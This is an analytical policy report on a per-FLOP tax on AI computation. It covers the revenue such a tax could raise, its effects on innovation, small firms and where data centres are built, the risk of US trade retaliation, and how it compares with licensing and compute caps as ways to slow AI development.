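Sales and profits also rose at the older, larger firms. Braun takes this as a sign that the generous credit had led them to buy robots that weren't worth their full price. But a further test, meant to show that the change in investment caused the gains, is too weak to rely on because the reform barely affected how much these firms invested in total. The statistic measuring the test's strength was 0.19, and economists usually look for at least 10.

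*Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that firms in Japan eligible for a tax credit on productive equipment adopted more robots. This supports the general finding that firms respond to the tax treatment of robots.

A FLOP tax might have quite different effects from South Korea's subsidy cut. The subsidy may have encouraged firms to buy too many robots, whereas a new tax could lead firms to use too little computation. South Korea also had the world's highest concentration of robots in 2021, about 1,000 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, so an extra robot may have added less there than elsewhere. The subsidy was a tax credit for purchases, so cutting it was more like taxing chips than charging for each operation.

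AI may also affect different workers than robots did. *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies* found that AI and related technologies in Korea reduced employment mainly among highly skilled workers and women, especially in services outside information technology. Robots had mostly displaced less skilled men in factories. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity* (Park and Shin, 2025) found that Korean firms hired more people after adopting AI or robots, but that only AI raised output per worker. If that pattern holds elsewhere, discouraging AI would sacrifice more productivity than discouraging robots did. Labour's share of income also fell at the firms that adopted AI, which is the trend that worries supporters of a compute tax.

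### How much money a compute tax could raise

At low rates, a FLOP tax would raise little. At $0.10 per 10^18 FLOP, OpenAI would owe $100 million for a year of inference, based on Bornstein and Bedi's estimate of 10^27 FLOP. If each query used ten times as many tokens, it would owe about $1 billion. Replacing even 1 per cent of US payroll taxes would mean raising $18 billion, which would require about $250 billion of chip time at Fernhill's costs. This fits Korinek's view that a compute tax would make little difference to public finances.

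The tax base could grow quickly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted by Wachter, expects the industry to spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure. If American companies used $2 trillion of chip time a year, the same tax would raise about $144 billion, or 8 per cent of current payroll taxes. This figure is optimistic because it ignores computation that companies would avoid or move abroad.

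Bayesian Investor's *Safety Net When AIs Take Our Jobs* (2025), a finance blog post, gives a much larger estimate. In its scenario, half of American workers lose their jobs at about the same time, around 2030. Federal revenue falls by $700 billion a year, and unemployment benefits and other support cost an extra $3 trillion. To help close the gap, the blogger proposes two taxes that would together raise roughly $1.3 trillion a year. One is a charge of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour on businesses' grid electricity, with a rebate of $5,000 for each human employee. The other is a 200 per cent tax on powerful AI chips.

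The post doesn't divide the $1.3 trillion between the two taxes. If chips accounted for $1 trillion of it, companies would have to buy $500 billion of them a year, before tax, even after the tax had tripled the price. In early 2026 the United States was importing computer processing units at a rate of about $286 billion a year, so the estimate depends on the industry growing rapidly and on buyers hardly reacting to the tax.

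In July 2026, the blogger Bayesian Investor replied to Albrecht, agreeing that the tax would be wasteful in normal times. The proposal is for a temporary emergency in which better taxes are already close to their limits and the government risks a debt crisis. Data centres take years to move, so the tax could raise money before much of the computing it taxes left the country. The blogger argues that avoiding ruin matters more than economic efficiency in such an emergency.

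The reply is reasonable if the emergency is as severe as the blogger expects, but it is not clear from the numbers that the tax would be needed. In the July post, the blogger writes that the other taxes would leave a gap of a trillion dollars. On the December figures, a 30 per cent value-added tax, a higher corporate tax and a land tax would together raise about $3.4 trillion of the $3.7 trillion required, leaving a gap of about $0.3 trillion. The gap would be larger if the government also had to rescue the banks, as the blogger expects in the earlier post. The chip tax would also require the government to track computing hardware unusually strictly, and the blogger considers the necessary enforcement almost as drastic as that needed to stop AI progress altogether.

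## Effects on innovation, smaller developers and the location of data centres

A FLOP tax would make experiments cost more, so developers would run fewer of them. But developers would also work harder to get the same results from less computation, because each operation they avoided would save them more money.

### Which experiments would stop

At $0.10 per 10^18 FLOP, the tax adds about 7 per cent to Fernhill's computing costs. A research team with a fixed budget could then afford about 93 experiments for every 100 it ran before. If the team dropped the ideas it thought least promising, it would probably lose less than 7 per cent of its useful results, although researchers are often wrong about which ideas will work.

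The tax on a small experiment would be trivial. Suppose Fernhill tests a new design by training a model with 2 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. That takes 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $670 in chip time and $48 in tax. But some improvements disappear in larger models, so Fernhill would want to confirm the result in a larger trial. A trial a tenth the size of its main training run would cost $8.3 million, plus $600,000 in tax.

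Some research has no good substitute for computation. Studying how abilities change with scale requires training large models, and reinforcement learning on long tasks requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts. In other work, developers can use better data or methods instead, such as paying experts to write training examples, removing duplicates from a dataset, compressing a finished model or starting from one that somebody else has trained. Scientists who study how models work internally can also learn a lot from small ones. The tax would shift research towards work that needs less computation, even if total spending stayed the same.

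### What income taxes did to inventors

There is no FLOP tax to study, so the best evidence on taxes and invention comes from income taxes. In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2021) tracked American inventors who had patented since 1920 and compared their output and movements with state and federal tax rates. To separate the effect of taxes from local economic conditions, they compared inventors in different tax brackets in the same state and year. They also used changes in federal rates, which no single state controls.

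A state's patents fell by 1.3 to 2.8 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in the share of profits that companies kept after tax. A rise in corporate tax from 25 to 26 per cent lowers that share from 75 to 74 per cent, so it would cut the state's patents by roughly 2 to 4 per cent. The average quality of patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, hardly changed.

Much of the innovation that a state lost to higher corporate taxes probably moved to other states. Akcigit and colleagues attribute most of the state-level effect of these taxes to inventors' choice of where to live. Individually, inventors employed by companies produced only about 0.5 per cent fewer patents for each 1 per cent fall in the after-tax share. High corporate taxes also deterred inventors from other states far more than they drove out local ones.

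These results apply only partly to a FLOP tax. An income tax takes a share of what a successful invention earns, and companies can usually deduct their research costs. A FLOP tax would apply to the research itself, including failed experiments, so it would probably discourage risky work more per dollar raised. It would also give researchers less reason to move, because they could move the computation instead, as when a scientist in California runs an experiment on chips in Norway.

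### Whether expensive computation makes developers more efficient

Developers already have a strong reason to save computation because they pay for it. Avoiding 10^18 FLOP saves Fernhill $1.39 without the tax and $1.49 with it. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to an estimate from Stanford's AI Index cited in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). At that pace, about nine days of progress would offset the 7 per cent price rise caused by the tax.

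Bornstein and Bedi are more hopeful that a modest incentive would help. They draw on the Porter hypothesis, which holds that environmental rules can push companies to find improvements they would otherwise miss. Research on carbon prices supports a limited version of this idea. In 2016 the economists Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared companies covered by the EU's carbon market with similar companies outside it. They found that the market increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 per cent among the companies it covered, without reducing their other patents. Those companies accounted for a small part of European invention, so total low-carbon patenting rose by only about 1 per cent.

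A carbon price, like a FLOP tax, charges for each unit, but it often applies to something that used to be free. Many companies paid nothing to emit carbon dioxide before the EU's carbon market opened, whereas computation has always been expensive. Fuel taxes are a closer match because drivers would pay for fuel even without the tax. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that carmakers patented more electric and hybrid technology, and less combustion-engine technology, when fuel prices including tax were higher.

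US export controls have made computation scarce for Chinese AI developers. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier rules. Bornstein and Bedi argue that the controls led DeepSeek to develop more efficient models, which matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. Fortune (2026) similarly reports that Chinese developers learned to economise on computation because it was scarce, which allowed them to cut prices.

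Jin and colleagues counted how often programmers "forked" open-source language-model projects, or made their own copies to work on. Around major US policy changes, forks rose by 0.143 a week per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The Chinese increase was about 12 times as large, but it amounts to only one extra fork per project every seven weeks. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards compression, cheaper fine-tuning and more efficient inference. Jin and colleagues describe these as associations. The release of ChatGPT may also explain them, since it came less than two months after the first controls and drew developers everywhere into this kind of work.

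Greater efficiency has not closed the gap with American companies. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, its own paper put the model 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, put the gap at about eight months. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. V4 roughly matched American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported but trailed them on those that CAISI had chosen in advance.

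CAISI found V4 more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in its comparison, on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the task, V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Chris McGuire argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the remaining gap is a sign that the export controls are working. The controls could still have encouraged efficiency, since the savings may have made up for only some of the missing chips. But V4 may not be a good example of what developers do when chips are scarce, because an unnamed senior US official has said that DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the controls.

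Export controls are also much harsher than a ten-cent tax. A Chinese company may be unable to buy enough of the best chips legally at any price, while Fernhill could carry on as before by paying 7 per cent more. China's experience therefore doesn't test Bornstein and Bedi's belief that much milder incentives could also steer companies towards efficiency.

The two policies also reward different savings. When chips are scarce, any technique that gets more work out of them is valuable. A FLOP tax would reward DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design because it reduces the number of operations. PagedAttention manages a chip's memory better, which lets the chip serve two to four times as much text in the same time, but the number of operations is almost unchanged, so Fernhill would owe almost the same tax. Savings in operations would also let developers build more capable models below a given threshold,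 which is a problem if the tax is meant to limit risk.

### Small firms

A flat tax takes a broadly similar share of every company's computing bill, though the share is somewhat larger for companies that pay less per FLOP. A large technology company that designs its own chips and pays $1 for 10^18 FLOP would face a 10 per cent increase, compared with about 5 per cent for a start-up that rented H100s at October's average price.

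The start-up could still suffer more. If it spent 60 per cent of its budget on computation, its total costs would rise by about 3 per cent. The giant's would rise by 1 per cent if computation made up a tenth of its spending.

Paperwork can be a bigger burden than the tax rate. Suppose that keeping records and paying for an audit costs any company $200,000 a year. That is 0.02 per cent of what Fernhill spends on chip time, but 4 per cent for a start-up that spends $5 million, and it adds more than half to the start-up's tax bill of about $360,000. Faivre and Cen expect a tax to burden small firms less than other kinds of AI regulation, because nearly all firms already keep accounts and file tax returns. That argument is convincing for a tax on cloud bills, but a FLOP return also requires utilisation rates and number formats. Ordinary accounts don't include these, so small firms would depend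 on their cloud provider to prepare the return.

An annual allowance of 10^25 FLOP would exempt the start-up, which uses only about 3.6 × 10^24. However, rules that exempt small companies can discourage them from growing. In France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees, economists have found an unusual number of firms with 49. An allowance would have a weaker effect than such a cutoff, but it would discourage mergers. If two start-ups each used their full allowance and then combined, they would owe $1 million a year more. A government worried about concentration in the AI industry might see discouraging mergers as an advantage.

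Big companies may also have more influence over the law. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies could lobby for narrow definitions and exemptions that protect themselves and shift the burden to smaller firms. They cite research linking corporate lobbying to lower effective tax rates. A tax schedule with many special cases would give lobbyists more provisions to try to change than a flat rate with one allowance.

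### Universities and open-weight developers

High computing costs had pushed universities away from frontier research long before anyone proposed a FLOP tax. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that serving OpenAI's customers would take at least 120,000 H100 chips, costing $3.6 billion. They use a low figure for the chip's speed, but even the usual figure would put the cost at about $500 million, more than almost any university could afford. They also note that nearly 70 per cent of people who completed AI doctorates in 2023 took jobs in industry.

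A university below the allowance might gain from the tax at first. While chip owners absorbed the tax by charging lower rents, the university would pay the lower rent and no tax, so its computation would cost about 7 per cent less. The benefit would fade as rents recovered.

A developer that gives away an open-weight model has to pay the training tax from other income, whereas Fernhill can recover the tax from its customers. The people who run the open-weight model pay any tax on inference.

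Developers who release their models arguably deserve generous treatment, because a released model saves other people from training their own. Jin and colleagues found that the best versions fine-tuned by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the developer's official release of the same size, especially among small models. A tax on training would give people more reason to reuse models in this way.

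Faivre and Cen mention an exemption for open-weight models as one option for a tax aimed at profit-driven harm. At the flat rate, the exemption would save Fernhill $6 million, far too little to make the company give away a model that earns $1.8 billion a year. But under the squared schedule, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would incur $10 billion in tax. Its developer might then publish the model's weights to avoid the bill, so a tax meant to discourage dangerous models could lead to one being available to everyone. A larger allowance for open research would be safer than a full exemption.

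### Which computation would move abroad

Training can move easily to another country that has suitable chips available. A 10-gigabit connection could send Fernhill's 50 trillion training tokens, roughly 200 terabytes, abroad in about two days and bring back the finished model in minutes.

Moving inference far from its customers adds little delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so sending a question 6,000 kilometres and getting a reply adds roughly 60 milliseconds. That matters for a voice assistant or a robot, but not for a chatbot or software agent that takes several seconds to answer. Bayesian Investor counts the need for fast replies among the reasons that data centres would not leave quickly, but contracts and laws that require hospitals or banks to keep data in the country may be stronger obstacles.

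The tax would give developers more reason to move training abroad than to move the work of serving customers. A chip training a model at 40 per cent utilisation would incur 14.4 cents of tax an hour, while one serving customers at 10 per cent would incur 3.6 cents. The training chip's electricity costs 12 cents an hour, so an untaxed foreign site would be as attractive to Fernhill as a domestic one with free power.

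Existing data centres would mostly stay open, so the tax would mainly affect where companies built new ones. A new site needs land, a grid connection and a supply of chips, and US export controls limit how many advanced chips some countries can buy. ITIF points out that AI companies were already looking at Brazil and Mexico as local opposition to data centres grew in the United States, and that the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a hub. A permanent tax could lose a large part of its base within a few years, as owners replaced old chips with new ones installed elsewhere.

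Evidence from American states suggests that taxes can strongly affect where companies build data centres. In 2019 Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated that 90 per cent of the investment by companies using the state's sales tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies of incentives for businesses in general and concluded that incentives typically changed between 2 and 25 per cent of location decisions. Data centres may be unusually responsive because they spend so much on equipment and can serve customers from many places. But Virginia's figure is uncertain because nobody can observe what companies would have done without the exemption.

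The sales tax exemption saves a company around $1,800 on a $30,000 chip in northern Virginia, where the tax is about 6 per cent. A ten-cent FLOP tax would cost about $5,000 over four years if the chip did training and about $1,260 if it served customers at low utilisation. If Virginia imposed the FLOP tax alone, companies would have a much stronger reason to train models in another state than the exemption gave them to come to Virginia. A national tax would cause less movement, because moving abroad is harder than moving to another state. Virginia's new electricity tax could eventually provide better evidence, but it is only a few months old.

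Companies could avoid some of the tax without moving any chips abroad. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers used Chinese open-weight models at broadly similar rates. If the United States taxed training, more American companies might download a model trained in China and adapt it, paying at most a few hundred dollars in tax.

### Refunds and charges at the border

Carbon markets face the same problem, known as carbon leakage, and governments often respond by giving companies free permits to pollute. Bornstein and Bedi describe two ways of allocating them. A government can base the number of permits on each company's past emissions, which cuts pollution but does less to encourage investment in efficient technology. Or it can calculate the number by multiplying a company's output by a benchmark, such as 90 per cent of the industry's average emissions per tonne of steel.

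A FLOP tax could copy the benchmark by refunding a fixed amount for each token. If Fernhill used the industry's average of 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, it would owe 4 cents per million tokens and get 3.6 cents back. Its yearly inference tax would fall from $15 million to about $1.5 million, so it would have little reason to leave. It would still save the full tax on every operation it avoided. But a company selling a model a tenth as large would owe 0.4 cents and receive 3.6 cents, so it could profit by producing worthless tokens. Separate benchmarks for large and small models would prevent that, but they would remove much of the reward for using a smaller model. Training has no obvious unit of output on which to base a refund.

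A country could instead tax imported AI services. The closest precedent is the European Union's carbon border charge, which makes importers pay for the emissions from making goods such as steel. It is meant to stop companies from moving production to countries with weaker rules.

If Fernhill moved all its chips abroad and kept selling to Americans, a border charge that matched the domestic tax would have to include 4 cents per million tokens for inference and a share of the $6 million for training. That share would be 1.6 cents per million tokens if Fernhill retired the model after one year and 0.8 cents if it did so after two, but the company may not know in advance how long it will use the model.

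Tokens arrive over the internet and don't pass through customs as steel does, so the government would have to collect the charge from the seller and rely on foreign records of the model's size and training history. It could use standard figures for companies that refused to supply their own, but the charge would then work much like a fixed charge per token. When an American company downloads a foreign open-weight model for free, there may be no seller to charge.

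### Agreements among countries

Faivre and Cen argue that countries could reduce relocation by adopting similar taxes together. An agreement would only need to include countries with enough power and chips to host large training runs. The United States could also put pressure on countries outside the agreement, because it already controls exports of the most advanced chips. But countries that stayed out could attract data centres from those that joined, and the incentive to stay out would grow with the tax rate.

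Earlier efforts to tax technology companies give little reason to expect a quick deal. In 2021 Austria and several other countries promised to repeal their digital services taxes once a new international agreement on taxing large companies was in place. Tax Foundation (2026) still listed the Austrian tax as in force in April 2026.

### American retaliation against digital taxes

A digital services tax applies to a large company's revenue from local users, even if the company has no office in the country. Austria charges 5 per cent on the online advertising revenue of groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and Austrian revenue of at least €25 million. American officials call such taxes discriminatory because most of the companies above the thresholds are American. A FLOP tax with a high threshold could face the same complaint, since American companies train many of the largest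 models.

The main American tool for retaliation is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative impose tariffs in response to foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden American commerce. In June 2021 the Trade Representative announced 25 per cent tariffs on goods from Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom over their digital taxes, but immediately suspended the tariffs, according to Saving Seafood (2021), a fishing-industry news service.

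Threats have since persuaded several governments to give up digital taxes. Canada repealed its 3 per cent tax in March 2026, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026). An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026), says that India dropped its tax on digital advertising and that Malaysia agreed not to tax American social media platforms.

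European governments have held out longer. In April the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said he had Section 301 actions against digital trade barriers in draft (Hubacker 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*). In June Trump threatened an immediate 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax, even one with a US trade agreement (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan 2026) reported that the EU would not back down.

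Retaliation could also hit European AI companies directly. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that American officials raised the possibility of fees or restrictions on foreign services and named the French AI developer Mistral among the companies that have benefited from access to the American market.

The United States can now impose tariffs quickly. The law firm Covington's guide *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that US officials took 82 days to reach findings against 60 economies in a case about forced labour, and that the tariffs took effect hours after they were announced. In July 2026 the United States also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods. That case covered ethanol, corruption and deforestation as well as Brazil's rules on digital trade, so it is weak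 evidence of how the United States would respond to a digital tax alone.

For a small country, the risk of US retaliation could easily outweigh the revenue. If Argentina charged Fernhill for the computation behind a tenth of its sales, it would raise about $2.1 million a year at the ten-cent rate. Even with many such companies paying, the revenue would be small compared with the cost of a tariff on everything Argentina sells to the United States. The EU has more power to retaliate in turn, but its carbon border charge is now being challenged too. Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026) reported in October that the United States was investigating the charge as discriminatory.

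A FLOP tax limited to domestic data centres would avoid most of this conflict, but it would leave imported AI untaxed. If the United States adopted a FLOP tax and wanted to protect it with a border charge, it would have to justify the kind of measure it is now challenging in Europe.

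## Using the tax to slow or steer AI development

A tax of ten cents per 10^18 FLOP would barely delay a developer's next model. To slow AI development noticeably, a FLOP tax would have to cost developers about as much as the computation itself, and even then the delay might be only a few months.

### How high the tax would have to be

Bornstein and Bedi offer a simple model of how a company decides how much computation to use. It covers the inference a company performs in a year, but the same reasoning gives a rough answer for training. Suppose a company uses *x* FLOP at a cost of *a* each. More computation lowers the AI model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, which Bornstein and Bedi write as 1/x^k. The company chooses the *x* that makes the sum of the loss and the cost as small as possible:

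1/x^k + a × x.

At the best point, one more FLOP reduces the loss by exactly as much as it costs, so k/x^(k+1) = a. A tax of *t* per FLOP raises the cost to *a* + *t*, and the company then chooses

x = (k/(a + t))^(1/(k+1)).

Compared with the untaxed choice, computation halves when 1 + t/a equals 2^(k+1). Bornstein and Bedi do not specify *k*. Early measurements of how language models improve with training compute give a value of about 0.05, which means that doubling the computation lowers the loss by about 3.4 per cent. Since 2^1.05 is about 2.07, the tax that halves computation is about 107 per cent of the cost of computation. For Fernhill, which pays $1.39 per 10^18 FLOP, that is a tax of $1.49. The company's total spending would barely change, but just over half of it would go to the government.

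Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, so a tax that halved the compute in every developer's training runs would delay runs of any given size by 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of fourfold to sixfold growth, which corresponds to a delay of 4.6 to 6 months.

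| Tax per 10^18 FLOP | Tax as a share of computing cost | Size of training runs, compared with no tax | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 7 per cent | 94 per cent | 2 weeks |
| $1.49 | 107 per cent | 50 per cent | 5 months |
| $6.14 | 442 per cent | 20 per cent | 1 year |
| $39 | 2,800 per cent | 4 per cent | 2 years |

A percentage tax delays development only once. After the initial drop, the computation used in training runs would again grow fivefold a year. A fixed charge per FLOP could also reduce the growth rate. According to Epoch AI, spending on training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys 49 per cent more chip performance each year. If the fixed charge were much larger than the cost of the chips, cheaper chips would save developers very little, and growth in computation would slow towards 3.5-fold a year.

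### What the calculation leaves out

The model assumes that a lower loss has a known monetary value and that there is a single company with no rivals. If a developer expects that the first company with a new ability will win most of the customers, it might borrow more and pay the tax instead of training a smaller model. The model also leaves out foreign data centres and the possibility of getting the same result with fewer operations.

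It also holds the pre-tax price of computation constant, which is unrealistic for the first few months. At $1.49 per 10^18 FLOP, each of Fernhill's training chips would incur $2.14 of tax an hour, more than its $2 rent. But chip owners would absorb much of the tax at first by lowering rents, which could fall to the 12 cents an hour that electricity costs. Fernhill would then pay $2.26 an hour including tax, 13 per cent more than before. By the same formula, it would at first cut its computation by about 11 per cent, and the cut would take years to reach half.

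The same tax would cause a longer delay if the computation used in training runs grew more slowly, as it may soon. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and expects them to reach nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs would probably not be worthwhile. Leading laboratories have also been using a growing share of the world's AI chips, but Epoch AI notes that once that share is much larger, their growth will depend more on how quickly the world produces chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the computation used in training runs grew at that rate, halving it would cause a delay of nine months.

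### Whether operations measure danger

A five-month delay in computation would delay AI's abilities by less than five months, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in computation, this is equivalent to computation growing 15-fold to 300-fold a year. If the tax didn't affect the search for better methods, halving the computation would set abilities back by only 1.5 to 3 months.

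The tax might slow that search, because researchers need computation to test new methods, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. But many tests are small. Fernhill would owe only about $700 in tax for testing a new design on a model with 2 billion parameters, even at the $1.49 rate.

As training methods become more efficient, any fixed tax-free allowance covers increasingly capable models. An ability that takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP of training today might take 2 × 10^25 next year at the slowest estimated rate of improvement, or 10^24 at the fastest. At the fastest rate, the model would be well within an allowance of 10^25 FLOP, and its developer would owe no tax.

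Some dangerous systems may never need much computation. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compared models that divide a picture into labelled regions, a task with military uses such as selecting targets. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test, while Google's more general PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. A specialised model has an advantage on such a narrow task, so the result is weak evidence about general-purpose systems. But it shows that a developer could owe very little FLOP tax on a model that is unusually good at one sensitive job.

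Distillation also weakens the link between the tax owed and the danger a model poses. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that distillation lets a small model keep much of a larger one's performance without repeating the original training. At $1.49 per 10^18 FLOP, Fernhill would owe $89 million for training its large model but only about $4 million for distilling it into the small one. The tax would slow the company that first develops an ability much more than those that copy it. Fine-tuning uses even less computation, typically under 1 per cent of the original training compute according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and people can use it to remove a model's safeguards.

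A FLOP tax on all computation would cover models that gain abilities by reasoning for longer, which rules based only on training compute miss. But harmful use may involve very few operations. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. A criminal group that ran a stolen model for a year on eight chips like Fernhill's, at 10 per cent utilisation, would owe about $2,500 at the ten-cent rate and $37,500 at the higher one, and it might not file a tax return.

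Another difficulty is that two equally large training runs may not add the same risk. A carbon tax can reasonably charge every driver the same amount per litre, because a thousand cars do roughly a thousand times as much damage to the climate as one. But if five companies each train a model with 10^27 FLOP, a flat tax would charge them all the same, even though the first may add most of the danger by showing that such a model is possible and pushing the others to catch up.

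Whether the first model of its kind should be taxed more than later ones depends on the danger, which can't be determined by counting operations. If people fear that the most advanced AI will escape human control, the first model probably deserves the highest charge. But if they fear criminal misuse, the fifth model could add as much risk as the first, especially if its developer took fewer precautions.

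FLOP counts are more useful for deciding which models to inspect than for deciding how much tax to charge. *Beyond Training* concludes that training compute thresholds are a useful first screen but aren't enough on their own to govern AI. If a harmless model exceeds a threshold, an inspector can test it and clear it, but a tax has no such second step, so the developer would still have to pay.

### Safety work uses computation too

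Developers test models for dangerous abilities by running them many times, and they use other AI models to watch for misuse. Suppose Fernhill used a model a tenth the size of its main one to read everything its customers sent and received. This would take about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year. The tax on it would be $1.5 million at the ten-cent rate but about $22 million at $1.49, enough to tempt the company to check only a sample.

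A high tax on inference could also make models harder to monitor. *Beyond Training* lists monitoring a model's written reasoning as one way to verify its behaviour. Computing costs already give developers a reason to train models that reach an answer with less written reasoning. A tax would strengthen that incentive, and inspectors would have less to read.

The law could exempt computation used for safety work, but auditors would struggle to define it. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it more useful to customers. A limited credit would be easier to run. For example, developers could deduct the tax on computation used for safety tests and monitoring, up to 10 per cent of their total tax bill.

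In the World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a stronger reward for better safeguards. Developers would need permits for large training runs, and those whose safeguards were rated more highly by independent evaluators would need fewer permits for each unit of computation.

Christoph doesn't give figures, but suppose a developer with strong safeguards needed 0.8 permits per unit and one with weak safeguards needed 1.5. Fernhill would need permits for 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP with strong safeguards and 9 × 10^25 with weak ones. If permits cost $1.49 per 10^18 FLOP, strong safeguards would save it about $62 million. The same adjustment could apply to a tax rate. This approach would reward safety far more than a simple exemption, but a lot of money would depend on the evaluators' judgement, so developers would have a strong incentive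 to influence them.

### Legal thresholds and licences

The United States has also used FLOP to assign legal duties, though with a higher threshold than the European Union's 10^25. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws also use the 10^26 threshold.

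In October 2026, a bill drafted by Anthropic circulated in Congress and started a dispute over a possible federal threshold. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). It treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

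Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts today's leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. If leading training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow a hundredfold in less than three years, so any fixed threshold soon covers companies well behind the leaders. Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

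A tax with an allowance avoids part of this problem. At the ten-cent rate, a company that trained a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would owe $100,000. A safety law might require the same company to hire staff and commission the same tests as a much larger rival. The tax also gives a company far above the threshold a reason to use less computation, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model or fix any problems found.

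Congress is considering stronger rules, including three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would impose the strictest licensing of the three, requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. As introduced in July, it set different duties for developers of different sizes (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

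A licensing agency can refuse a particular model, while a tax lets any company with enough money go ahead. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat a tax as permission to cause harm, which is especially worrying when money can't undo the damage. A regulator couldn't examine millions of drivers individually, but it could examine each frontier model, because only a handful of companies can train one.

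Licensing the release of a model can still come too late. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, no government can be sure that every copy is gone, since the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A tax on training applies earlier, but it doesn't depend on what the developer is building. A licence for training would also apply early and would let the regulator refuse, but the regulator would have to judge a model that didn't exist yet.

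### Caps and tradable permits

Governments could limit computation directly instead of taxing it. Barnett describes an international agreement that would ban training above a set number of FLOP and move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres. It would also restrict research that made the limit less effective, but people could keep using existing models. This would need far more monitoring than an ordinary tax, though a tax high enough to cause years of delay would create a similar incentive to cheat.

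Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all computation for AI development would be too harsh and damaging to research. They propose permits for inference only, which the government would give to large companies for free. Companies could save spare permits or sell them to others.

In the model, the price of a permit has the same effect as a tax, because even a company that got its permits for free gives up the chance to sell each one it uses. If the permit price is *b* per FLOP, the company chooses x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is the earlier formula with *b* in place of *t*. A permit price of $1.49 per 10^18 FLOP would halve computation, just as a tax of $1.49 would. The main difference is that the companies would keep the value of the permits unless the government auctioned them.

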